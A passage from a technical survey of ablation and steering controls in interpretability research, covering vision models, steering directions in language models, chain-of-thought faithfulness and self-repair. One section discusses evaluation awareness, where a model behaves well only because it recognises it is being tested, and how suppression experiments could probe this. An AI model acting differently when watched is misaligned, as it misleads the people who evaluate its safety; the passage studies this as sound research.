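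Each block has a mixer, the part that moves information between tokens. An attention mixer does this with weighted averages, and a Mamba mixer carries a running state along the sequence of tokens. The researchers replaced the mixer's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$ over 256 images and all token positions. Because the average covers all positions, this mean ablation also removes any part of the output that varies by position but is the same in every image.

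The ablation adds $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. The null leaves the mixer's output in the stream and adds a scrambled version of $\Delta$:

$$\text{ablation: } h + x + \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{null: } h + x + \Pi\Delta$$

The matrix $\Pi$ shuffles the channels. Kousar and Zia drew ten shuffles for each block and applied each one to every image and token. For example, if $\Delta = (4, 1, -2, 2)$, a shuffled null might add $(1, 2, 4, -2)$. Both vectors have length 5. The lengths match at every token of every image, so this control also avoids the problem of averaged statistics.

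Shuffling can put a large value into a channel that is normally quiet. The sign-flip null avoids this by keeping each value in its channel and reversing about half of the signs at random, which might give $(4, -1, -2, -2)$. This null replaces the output with its mean in channels that keep their sign, as the ablation does, and doubles the output's deviation from the mean in channels whose sign is reversed.

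Kousar and Zia consider the sign-flip null weaker because half of its channels match the ablation. But if later layers read a signal as a weighted sum over many channels, the loss in one half and the doubling in the other roughly cancel, so the signal survives on average. The cancellation works less well when a few channels dominate $\Delta$, as in one stage-3 Mamba mixer where 1% of the channels carried 29% of $\Delta$'s squared length.

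### The content effect and the equivalence test

For block $b$, the content effect is the accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation, in percentage points:

$$C_b = 100\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{real}}\big]$$

Each indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{null}}$ is averaged over the shuffles. A positive $C$ means the ablation lowered accuracy more than a perturbation of the same length did. If an ablation lowers accuracy by 3 points and its null lowers it by 1, $C$ is +2.

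A $C$ that does not differ significantly from zero may still be large if the measurement is noisy. Kousar and Zia therefore also tested for equivalence. They called the average $C$ over a network's blocks equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay between −0.10 and +0.10 points. They fixed this margin after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the runs with ten. For a typical block of MambaVision-T, the damage from the ten shuffles spanned 0.17 points, so two equally valid nulls can differ by more than any effect within the margin.

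The margin favours networks whose blocks do little damage, because a block that costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect much larger than that. Kousar and Zia also report a content share, which compares the size of the content effects with the size of the damage:

$$R = \left(\frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b d_b^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $d_b$ is the loss of accuracy under the real ablation, and $S_b$ is the squared content effect $C_b^2$ minus a correction for sampling noise, or zero if the correction is larger. $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

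### Most of MambaVision's damage is not specific to content

The table shows the drop in accuracy on 50,000 ImageNet images for each mixer of MambaVision-T, under the real ablation and under the shuffled null. In a label such as L2B4, the first number is the stage and the second is the block, both counted from zero.

| Block | Mixer | Real loss | Null loss | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2B0 | Mamba | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
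| L2B1 | Mamba | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| L2B2 | Mamba | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| L2B3 | Mamba | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| L2B4 | Attention | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 | Attention | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| L2B6 | Attention | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| L2B7 | Attention | 0.29 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| L3B0 | Mamba | 0.26 | 0.25 | +0.01 |
| L3B1 | Mamba | 0.21 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| L3B2 | Attention | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
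| L3B3 | Attention | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |

The null largely reproduces the pattern. Real and null losses have a rank correlation of 0.83, and the average $C$ is −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The end of the interval farther from zero is 13% of the size of the average loss, which is 0.34 points. The sign-flip null gave an average $C$ of −0.005. MambaVision-S and MambaVision-B also passed the equivalence test, with average $C$ values of −0.010 and +0.037.

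The average obscures differences between stages. In stage 2, the null did slightly more harm than the ablation at all four attention mixers, while in stage 3 it did less harm at both attention mixers. L3B3 is the only block whose effect remained significant after correction for testing 12 blocks. The null did almost no harm there, so most of the small loss from the ablation was specific to what it removed. L3B3 has the clearest evidence of content, but it ranks eighth of the 12 blocks by ablation score.

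### Fragile positions

Perturbations of the same relative size did very different amounts of damage at different places. At both L2B1 and L2B5, the perturbation was about 19% as long as the residual stream's vector, but the damage was 0.08 points from ablating L2B1 and 0.58 from ablating L2B5. The nulls reproduced this difference. Across the six attention mixers, damage from the nulls rose almost exactly linearly with the perturbation's relative length.

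In each stage of MambaVision, all the Mamba mixers come before all the attention mixers, so the stream's apparent fragility around attention could be due to either the type of mixer or its depth. The nulls separate the effect of content from those of size and position, but they can't separate the effect of mixer type from that of depth.

Kousar and Zia also replaced each mixer's output with its output on another image, which keeps the activation plausible. The blocks ranked almost the same under this resample ablation as under mean ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Resample ablation did significantly more damage at seven blocks and significantly less at none. Its average damage was about 0.52 points, roughly one and a half times that of mean ablation. Its perturbation is √2 times as long as mean ablation's, so size may account for the whole increase. The plausible replacement did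 more damage than the implausible but shorter one, which is evidence against implausibility as the main cause of the damage in this network.

### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

How closely the ablation matches the null depends on the measure. Accuracy changes only when the network's top answer changes from right to wrong or back. The log-probability of the true class responds to smaller changes, and by that measure almost every block of MambaVision-T had a significant content effect, of up to 0.1 nats. The blocks with a content effect also differed between the two measures. At L3B3, the ablation reduced accuracy more than the null did, but the null lowered the log-probability more.

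Log-probability depends on both how the network orders the classes and how confident it is. Suppose three classes have scores of 3, 2 and 0 before the network turns them into probabilities, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.71. If an intervention halves all the scores, that probability falls to 0.55, but the order stays the same. Kousar and Zia therefore also measured the rank of the true class among the 1,000 classes, which such rescaling does not change. They averaged $\log(1 + \text{rank})$, counting a correct answer as rank 0.

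By this measure, the nulls again reproduced the damage. The average content effect was 2% of the average damage with shuffling and 8% with sign flips. The differences in log-probability were therefore mostly changes in confidence. MambaVision is prone to such changes because its training made it underconfident. The intact model gives its top answer an average probability of 0.61, although that answer is right 82% of the time.

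### Content effects in DeiT and Swin

To be useful, a null must sometimes differ from the ablation. Kousar and Zia found large differences in DeiT-Small and Swin-T with the same method. Ablating DeiT's layer 1 caused a drop of 9.66 points and its null a drop of 5.44, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest content effect in Swin was 1.0 points, at a block where ablation caused a drop of 1.92 points and the null a drop of 0.92. After correction, seven of DeiT's 12 layers and eight of Swin's 12 blocks had significant effects.

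But some of these effects had the opposite sign. Ablating DeiT's layer 0 caused a loss of 1.4 points, while the null caused a loss of 10.1. DeiT has the largest effects of any network tested, yet its average is only −0.108 points because the positive and negative effects nearly cancel. A pooled $C$ near zero is therefore weak evidence unless the separate effects are also small, as they are in MambaVision.

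The content share $R$ has a different problem because it squares the content effect $C$. A null that does far more harm than the ablation therefore raises $R$ as much as the reverse, but only an ablation that does more harm than the null suggests that the network used the content. DeiT's published share is 0.91, but layer 0 alone supplies 74% of the sum of squared content effects. The table shows $R$ recalculated from the per-block results, with content effects only from blocks where the ablation did more harm than the null, but damage from all blocks.

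| Network | Published $R$ | Share of squared effects from blocks where the null did more harm | $R$ without those effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 0.91 | 75% | 0.45 |
| Swin-T | 0.24 | 55% | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-T | 0.20 | 53% | about 0.15 |

DeiT still has the largest share, but it is half the published value. Swin and MambaVision-T remain close together, which supports Kousar and Zia's conclusion that MambaVision is unusual mainly because ablating its blocks does so little damage. Swin's share is low partly because ablating its first block accounts for 70% of the squared damage. Without that block, the published version of $R$ would be about 0.43.

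The rank measure provides poor evidence that the last two stages of Swin contribute more specific content than MambaVision's blocks do. By this measure, those stages have a content share of 0.94, well above that of any MambaVision model. But about 90% of the squared effects behind this figure come from the last block, where the null did more harm than the ablation.

### Following one block through the protocol

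Kousar and Zia summarize their method in a checklist and apply it to L2B4, the first attention mixer in stage 2 of MambaVision-T. A standard analysis would rank L2B4 as the most important block in the network.

1. They computed the mean output over 256 images. These images were also part of the test set, but leaving them out changed no effect by more than 0.024 points.
2. They ablated the block and compared the answers with the intact model's on the same images. The loss of 1.13 points was the largest for any block and far beyond chance.
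3. They ran the nulls. The shuffled null cost 1.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across the ten shuffles, and the sign-flip null cost 1.35. Neither differed significantly from the real ablation after correction.
4. They compared the damage with the perturbation's size. L2B4 received the longest perturbation of any block, 30% of the length of the residual stream's vector, at one of the more fragile positions.
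5. They pooled the content effects over all blocks, tested for equivalence, and scaled the effects by damage.
6. They compared the three measures. The true class's $\log(1+\text{rank})$ rose by 0.0238 under the ablation and by 0.0235 and 0.0229 under the two nulls. The nulls lowered the log-probability slightly more.

The nulls leave L2B4's output in the stream but cause as large a loss as removing it, so the 1.13-point loss is not evidence that the network relies on the block's content. It also doesn't show that the content is useless, because other blocks may carry the same information. The checklist's next step tests this by removing several blocks together.

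### What the nulls leave open

The nulls match the length of $\Delta$ but not its direction. For a smooth measure such as the loss, the second-order expansion shows what this means. Averaged over many shuffles, the shuffled null does roughly the damage of isotropic noise, so the content effect for a block with $D$ channels is approximately

$$C \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[g\cdot\delta] + \tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) - \frac{\operatorname{tr}H\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{D}\right)$$

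The first term is the benefit of the block's input-specific content. The bracket is positive if the network is more sensitive than average in the directions in which the block's output varies, so $C$ can be positive even without that benefit. If the network is less sensitive than average in those directions, the bracket is negative and can cancel a real benefit, so a $C$ near zero does not prove that the benefit is zero.

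Kousar and Zia acknowledge that sensitive directions will look like content, and they rely on the sign-flip and resample results to limit the problem. The sign-flip null matches each channel's variance but not the correlations between channels. Resampling matches both but makes the perturbation longer. A closer control would keep the block's output and add another image's deviation from the mean, rescaled to the length of $\Delta$. This would match length, position and, approximately, covariance, as Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures of real activations do in GPT-2.

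The null can also be unnatural in ways that the ablation is not. The clearest example is DeiT's layer 0, which Kousar and Zia mention to show how harsh shuffling can be when a few channels hold very large values. This is unlikely to explain the MambaVision-T results, because the sign-flip null gave nearly the same ones. Kousar and Zia report no sign-flip results for DeiT or Swin. If shuffling also inflated the null damage in DeiT's layers 1 to 3, the content effects there are larger than the published ones.

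Estimates from a single shuffle can be misleading. Three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points with one shuffle, but these fell to between 0 and 0.09 with ten. In Swin's first block, the estimate fell from 1.65 to 0.32 points. The damage there varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the average of ten still has a standard error of about 0.42. Kousar and Zia count this block among Swin's six significant positive effects because their intervals reflect variation between images but not between shuffles. Five of the six remain significant when both sources of variation are included.

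Averages over many blocks are steadier, as Kousar and Zia found when they compared one shuffle with ten. Averages over many edits are probably steadier too in *DV-Lens* (2026), which pairs each of 3,024 edits to language models' weights with one random edit of the same length. The real edits succeeded 30.8% of the time and the random ones 3.1%. The researchers caution that one random draw per edit doesn't measure how much the random results vary.

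The measured content effect also depends on the reference mean. Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on images 384 pixels wide instead of 224. The average content effect was +0.23 points with means computed at the new size, but −0.005 with the old means. A mean $c$ from the wrong distribution adds the constant vector $c - \mu$ to the perturbation on every image. The null then contains a scrambled version of the same large vector, and the damage from both can hide the difference in content. The result at 384 pixels also shows that MambaVision's small content effects are not a fixed property of the network, although its developers did not train it at that size.

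This caution also applies to another of their experiments. On pictures with added noise, ablating the first Mamba mixer, L2B0, lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its null did, while ablating L2B4 lowered it by 4.0 points less than its null did. Kousar and Zia interpret such differences as a sign that content effects appear when the input changes. But they used means from clean pictures, so part of each perturbation was the gap between clean and noisy averages. Repeating the test with means from noisy pictures would show how much of the effect remains.

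## What equal-size controls have shown in language models

Researchers who intervene in language models have used a wider range of controls than Kousar and Zia's nulls, from random vectors to activations from carefully chosen prompts. In four studies from 2026, the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of control.

### A random direction: declining to answer

A language model may decline to answer because a question is ambiguous, because it lacks the knowledge, or because the request is harmful. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in activation space for each of these reasons. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make the model decline, such as a question about who wrote a famous novel and the same question about an invented one. From 64 pairs for each reason, they computed the difference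 between the two average activations and scaled it to length 1. They then added a multiple $m$ of this direction $\hat r$ to the activations of Qwen3-4B, at one layer at a time:

$$x' = x + m\,\hat r$$

Itai and colleagues used steering rather than ablation, but their experiment raises the same question of whether the direction or the size of the change matters. With $m = 16$, adding a direction in some of the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. As a control, they used random directions with the same values of $m$ and found no clear systematic change. They concluded that the effect comes from the direction of the perturbation, not its size.

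The control supports that conclusion only in comparison with an arbitrary direction. It used one run of generated answers, while the main experiment used three. With 128 questions of each type, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so one run could miss a small effect. In the model's 2,560 dimensions, a random vector of length 16 typically moves the activation only about 0.3 units along the abstention direction. Random vectors also differ from natural variation. Lee and Heimersheim found that GPT-2 is much more sensitive to natural variation than to isotropic noise.

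Two other comparisons in the study use perturbations of equal length and are more informative. Itai and colleagues also computed directions from unrelated collections of prompts, such as harmful instructions from one dataset and harmless ones from another. These directions had consistently smaller effects, probably because part of their length reflected differences in topic and style.

The other comparison is between the three reasons for declining. Itai and colleagues asked a model about a fictional character, and it expressed uncertainty. When they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress instead. The most effective directions for harm and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.19, so moving 16 units along one also moves the activation about 3 units along the other. The abstention directions had noticeable effects even at small strengths, so this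 overlap may be enough to explain the invented answer. The direction for harmful requests is therefore not specific to harm, and a random control could not have shown this.

### Features of matched length: stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* tests faithfulness in five models. Each model answers a question twice, once directly and once after writing its reasoning. The researchers apply a sparse autoencoder at the answer position and select the features that are active in both runs. They subtract the combined vector of these features in the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They treat a large fall as evidence of faithfulness.

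Two of the controls remove features that are active only in the direct run. One removes as many as there are shared features, and the other removes enough to match the shared features' combined length. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the answer. Its last column shows the fall after removing the largest active features, again as many as there are shared ones.

| Model and task | Shared features | Equal number | Equal length | Largest features |
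|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science questions | 0.924 | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.935 |
| Gemma-2-9B, science questions | 0.810 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science questions | 0.371 | 0.195 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics problems | 0.169 | 0.096 | 0.066 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics problems | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.036 |

The paper describes the controls' effects as close to zero. This is fair for Gemma but not for Llama, where the equal-length control did 47% as much damage as the real ablation on science questions and 62% as much on mathematics.

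In Llama, the controls probably also fell short of the size they were meant to match. On the science questions, an average of 18.7 features were active in the direct run, and 13.5 of them were shared. That left only 5.2 features from which to build controls matching the 13.5 in number and length. If all features contributed perpendicular vectors of equal length, the 5.2 would together reach 62% of the required length. With so few features available, both controls would remove nearly all of them, which would explain why their results are so similar. A control of the full length would probably have done more damage, so the gap of about 0.2 between the shared features and the control is probably an overestimate.

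A third control chose features that were active in only one of the two runs. Those active only in the run with written reasoning have a value of zero in the direct run, so subtracting them should change nothing. In Llama, fewer than half of the features this control could choose from were active in the direct run, and the control did about half as much damage as the equal-number control (0.098 compared with 0.195).

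The researchers also removed only the inactive features to check that this had no effect. The average fall in probability was small in most cases but reached 0.096 for Qwen3-1.7B on science questions. The autoencoder's reconstruction error may have caused this, because the paper's overview describes subtracting features from the reconstruction, although its formula subtracts them from the original activation.

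Matching the combined length also leaves open whether the shared features matter because they are shared or because they are individually large. Removing the largest features did almost exactly as much damage as removing the shared ones. The paper presents this as a sign that the shared features are important, since they weren't selected by size. But the result would be the same if the shared features were mostly the largest ones. Comparing small shared features with large unshared ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

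In a further test, the researchers left out the shared features that were active on more than 90% of questions and repeated the ablation with the rest. In both Qwen models, the effect was as large as before. On a set of logic questions, only 49% of the effect remained in Gemma-2-9B and 30% in Llama. Much of the damage in these two models therefore depended on features that hardly distinguish one question from another, which a control matched only in length can't detect.

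In Qwen and Gemma, the shared features support the answer to science questions far more than the other active features do. Even a perfect control, though, would not show that the written reasoning led to the answer, because the study includes only questions on which the model gave the same answer in both runs. Any feature that represents the chosen answer would be active in both, and removing it would do harm even if the model had chosen the answer first and written a justification afterwards. The researchers tried to rule this out by sparing the features that respond to an answer letter on its own, such as "B", and 99.7% of the effect remained. But a model may represent the choice of option B with different features from those it uses for the letter.

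### A different operation: next and previous

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used a control that is much closer to the intervention. She asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the next or previous item in a cycle of numbers from 0 to 15 or letters from a to p. The experiment tests whether the difference between "next" and "previous" carries over from one cycle to the other:

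1. Record the activation for "previous" on the number 3 and subtract the activation for "next" on the same number.
2. Add this difference to the activation for "next" on the letter i.
3. Measure whether the model's preference moves from j, the next letter, towards h, the previous one.

Shan paired each item with one five places further along, so the number 3 goes with the letter i (position 8, counting a as 0). This distinguishes the operation from the answer, because a difference that carried the source answer, 2, would favour c, the letter in position 2, rather than h.

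Let $M$ be the log-odds of h over j. Recovery measures how much of the natural difference between the two prompts the intervention reproduces:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{next}}}{M_{\text{previous}} - M_{\text{next}}}$$

Shan compared the real difference with 32 random vectors and with the difference between another pair of operations. The third operation is reflection, which turns the first item into the last, the second into the second-to-last, and so on. She discarded any control whose length did not exactly match that of the real difference at the precision of the computation. The table shows averages over both directions, from numbers to letters and from letters to numbers.

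| Vector added | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Difference from "next" to "previous" | 0.554 |
| Difference between another pair of operations | 0.287 |
| Random vectors | 0.034 |

94% of the recovery looks specific to the operation when compared with random vectors, but only 48% does when compared with the other pair of operations. Shan therefore does not attribute all of the recovery to the operation.

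But the stricter control may remove some of the effect Shan wanted to measure. Suppose each operation has its own vector, and adding "previous" and removing "next" each provide half of the recovery. Adding the difference from "next" to "reflection" also removes "next", so it would recover half as much as the real difference, close to the 52% that Shan found. Adding the difference from "reflection" to "next" would instead add "next" and push the model in the wrong direction. How to interpret the 0.287 therefore depends on which pair of operations the control used.

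Shan computed a separate difference for each number and letter, but she did not compare each one with the difference for the same change of operation in another item. Without that control, the result remains compatible with a single "next to previous" direction that works for every item.

The finding is also narrow. Shan specified 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations before examining the confirmation data, and only one passed in both halves of the study. Rerunning that combination with different software gave the same effect estimates, which checks the code but adds no new evidence about the model.

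### The same computation from another prompt: attention heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads that seem to have a clear role. He used four tests:

- Zeroing the head harms one kind of task more than others.
- A simple classifier can read the task from the head's activation.
- Restoring the head's original activation repairs the damage.
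- Moving the activation into another prompt makes the model perform the computation from the first prompt.

He studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the one Shan used, on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. In Qwen, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on time questions and by at most 0.486 nats on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired 6%. The head therefore seemed to contribute while the model was processing the question.

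Quirke then copied this head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as likely. A control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by more, 1.338 nats, and other possible answers also became more likely. The patch had therefore transferred general context, not the instruction to add.

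Another control uses a source prompt with the same answer but a different computation. For example, 3:00 plus two hours and 7:00 minus two hours both give 5:00. If patches from the two prompts make 5:00 more likely by similar amounts, the head may be carrying the answer or something associated with it. Quirke also used random perturbations of matched size. These can test for general fragility, but a random vector is unlikely to carry the context or answer found in a patch from a real prompt.

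Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and found no clean transfer in any of them. The estimates for these transfer tests lack complete confidence intervals. Quirke also ablated the heads by zeroing them, so some of the original damage may come from the loss of constant content.

A failure to transfer is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke checked this in two ways. First, his method recovered known function vectors when he added them to prompts that did not specify a task. Second, he trained three small networks to add and subtract. One of them formed a compact state that could override the requested operation, and the method found it. Neither check shows that the method would detect what attention heads carry in a large model, and Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent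 elsewhere.

Shan's result is compatible with his, even though both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. She changed the whole residual stream at the last position before the answer, about three-quarters of the way through the network. By that point, many heads and feed-forward layers may together have built a representation of the operation that no single head contains.

### How much of each effect the controls reproduced

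To make these results easier to compare, the table shows the effect of each control divided by the effect of the real intervention. The abstention study reported no comparable figure for its random directions.

| Intervention | Control | Share of the effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features, Qwen3-8B on science questions | Other active features, equal length | 15% |
| Shared features, Llama-3.1-8B on science questions | Other active features, equal length | 47% |
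| "Next" to "previous" | Random vectors | 6% |
| "Next" to "previous" | Another pair of operations | 52% |
| Head activation from an addition prompt | Same computation as the target | 111% |

Random directions show only that an arbitrary perturbation of the same size has little effect. Shan's second control comes closer to separating content from disturbance because it is also a difference between natural activations, but it may share some of the content. Quirke's same-computation control tests his claim most directly, by using a natural activation from a similar prompt without the computation that is supposed to transfer. Its size may differ from the real patch's, but that wouldn't explain why a patch without addition raised the addition answer just as much.

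### Detecting a disturbance and identifying it

Disturbing a model's activations can also change what it reports about itself. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the output of every attention and feed-forward layer at one sentence in the prompt. They either added Gaussian noise or applied dropout, which zeroes some entries and scales up the rest to compensate.

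These were large disturbances. If dropout sets a fraction $p$ of a vector's entries to zero, the expected squared length of the perturbation is $p/(1-p)$ times the squared length of the original vector. The main experiments on Qwen3-32B used values of $p$ from 0.18 to 0.54, which correspond to relative lengths of about 0.47 to 1.08. Zeroing the whole vector would give a relative length of 1.

When the models had to choose which of two sentences had been disturbed, all were at least about 80% accurate, and most reached 100%. A model could do this without detecting anything if the disturbance simply drew it towards that sentence. To test this, Fornasiere and colleagues kept the disturbance and changed the question, asking for example which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer in half of these trials, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. Within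 the range of strengths they used, the models scored at least 95%. The disturbance was the same size for both questions, so its size could not explain why the models' choices differed.

Detection was harder with only one sentence. When the sentence was undisturbed, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the greatest strengths, most models answered "yes" at least 66.0% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered "yes", although it located the disturbance well when choosing between two sentences. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a bias against answering "yes" rather than an inability to detect the disturbance.

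Identifying the type of disturbance was harder still. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger. This pattern did not appear with any of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples. Fornasiere and colleagues matched the ranges of dropout and noise by their effects on behaviour rather than by vector length, so the models may have learned partly from differences in size.

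In a concept-injection experiment, researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as the ocean, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything and, if so, what. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Jack Lindsey that Claude Opus 4.1 could identify such vectors. They also describe the main objection, which is that the vector makes related words more likely, so the model may name the concept without having noticed anything.

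Detection and identification therefore need different controls. To test detection, a researcher can inject a random vector of the same length. If the model reports something unusual as often as it does with the concept vector, it has detected the disturbance and not the concept. The noise experiments make this explanation plausible but don't establish it, because noise in every layer may disturb a model far more than one added vector. A random vector is of little use for testing identification because it has no correct name. The researcher can instead keep the concept vector and ask the model for something unrelated, such as the name of any place. If it says "ocean" as often as it does when asked to name the injected concept, that answer isn't evidence that it identified the concept.

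The two abilities may also develop at different times. The base version of Olmo3.1-32B could locate noise above chance before any fine-tuning. Fornasiere and colleagues report that, in earlier research, models learned to detect injected vectors only during later fine-tuning.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

These controls also matter for tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, safety evaluations will make it look safer than it is. A researcher could suppress the features or direction that represent being tested, then check whether the model misbehaves more often than when they suppress random features.

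Removing random features can be a poor control because most features are inactive at any given time. In the study of stated reasoning, one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 features, with about 105 active at a time. A random set of 50 would contain an active feature in only about a quarter of cases, so removing the set would usually change nothing. A useful control would remove active features whose combined vector is as long as the one the suppression removes.

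Using a random control vector of equal length would still not be enough if the direction for being tested overlaps with the one for refusing harmful requests. Suppose their cosine similarity is 0.19, the same as between the directions for harm and missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B. Subtracting 16 units along the test direction would also subtract about 3 units along the refusal direction. The model might then comply with more harmful requests because its refusals are weaker, while still recognising the test. The random vector would barely affect the refusal direction, so we would wrongly attribute the extra compliance to reduced evaluation awareness. A better control would have the same length and the same overlap with the refusal direction, but no relation to being tested.

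If suppression does not increase misbehaviour, this is only weak evidence that the model would behave well outside tests, because the model may still recognise the test through other features. It might also detect the disturbance and take it as a sign of a test. Fornasiere and colleagues raise the similar possibility that dropout could reveal to a model that it is being trained, although many developers no longer use it. Researchers could check for both problems by asking the model whether it is being tested, once under the suppression and once under a control of equal size.

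## When a small effect hides a large contribution

A small loss after ablation can understate how much a network relies on a component's content. GPT-2 small has three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output in indirect object identification. On this task, the right name's logit (the model's score for a token before scores are converted into probabilities) is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, supply the name when the usual three don't. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

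### Redundancy and self-repair

Redundancy and self-repair can both hide a large contribution. Under redundancy, two components supply the same information at the same time, and either is enough. Under self-repair, a later component changes its output after the ablation and makes up for part of the loss. In the table, components A and B each supply some evidence for the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is above 3.

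| Intervention | Redundancy (A + B) | Self-repair (A + B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 4, correct | 4 + 0, correct |
| Remove A | 0 + 4, correct | 0 + 4, correct |
| Remove B | 4 + 0, correct | 4 + 0, correct |
| Remove both | 0 + 0, wrong | 0 + 0, wrong |
| Remove A, hold B at its intact output | 0 + 4, correct | 0 + 0, wrong |

Removing A, B or both has the same effect on the answer whether or not B reacts to A's removal. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to remove A while preventing B from reacting. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by holding the backup heads they had identified at their intact outputs. The margin fell sharply, so at least part of the compensation there is self-repair.

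Gong and colleagues identified the backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. They also prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time may dismiss both the name movers and their backups.

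### How later layers respond

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. Its ablation effect is how far that logit falls under resample ablation. Ablating a layer also disrupts the later layers that read its output, so the researchers expected the ablation effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller.

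Ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the preferred token's logit, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, to lower it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. The attention layer's direct effect predicted the response best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance and nearly all of the response came from the feed-forward layers. This compensation occurred even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested as a cause of self-repair.

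Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads. They also used ordinary text instead of factual prompts, including a million tokens from the collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

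where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed from token to token. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, the most active neuron made up for 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

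### Normalisation as compensation

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or feed-forward layer could respond. Only the final layer normalisation comes between those heads and the logits. It divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, apart from the subtraction of the mean. If an ablation changes this factor to $S'$, the correct token's logit changes by

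$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

When the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1, and the normalisation amplifies whatever remains.

For example, suppose component A adds (7, 0) to the stream and component B adds (9, 12). The normalisation divides the total by its length, and the correct token's logit is ten times the first entry of the result.

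| | Stream | Length | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (16, 12) | 20 | 8 |
| A set to zero | (9, 12) | 15 | 6 |

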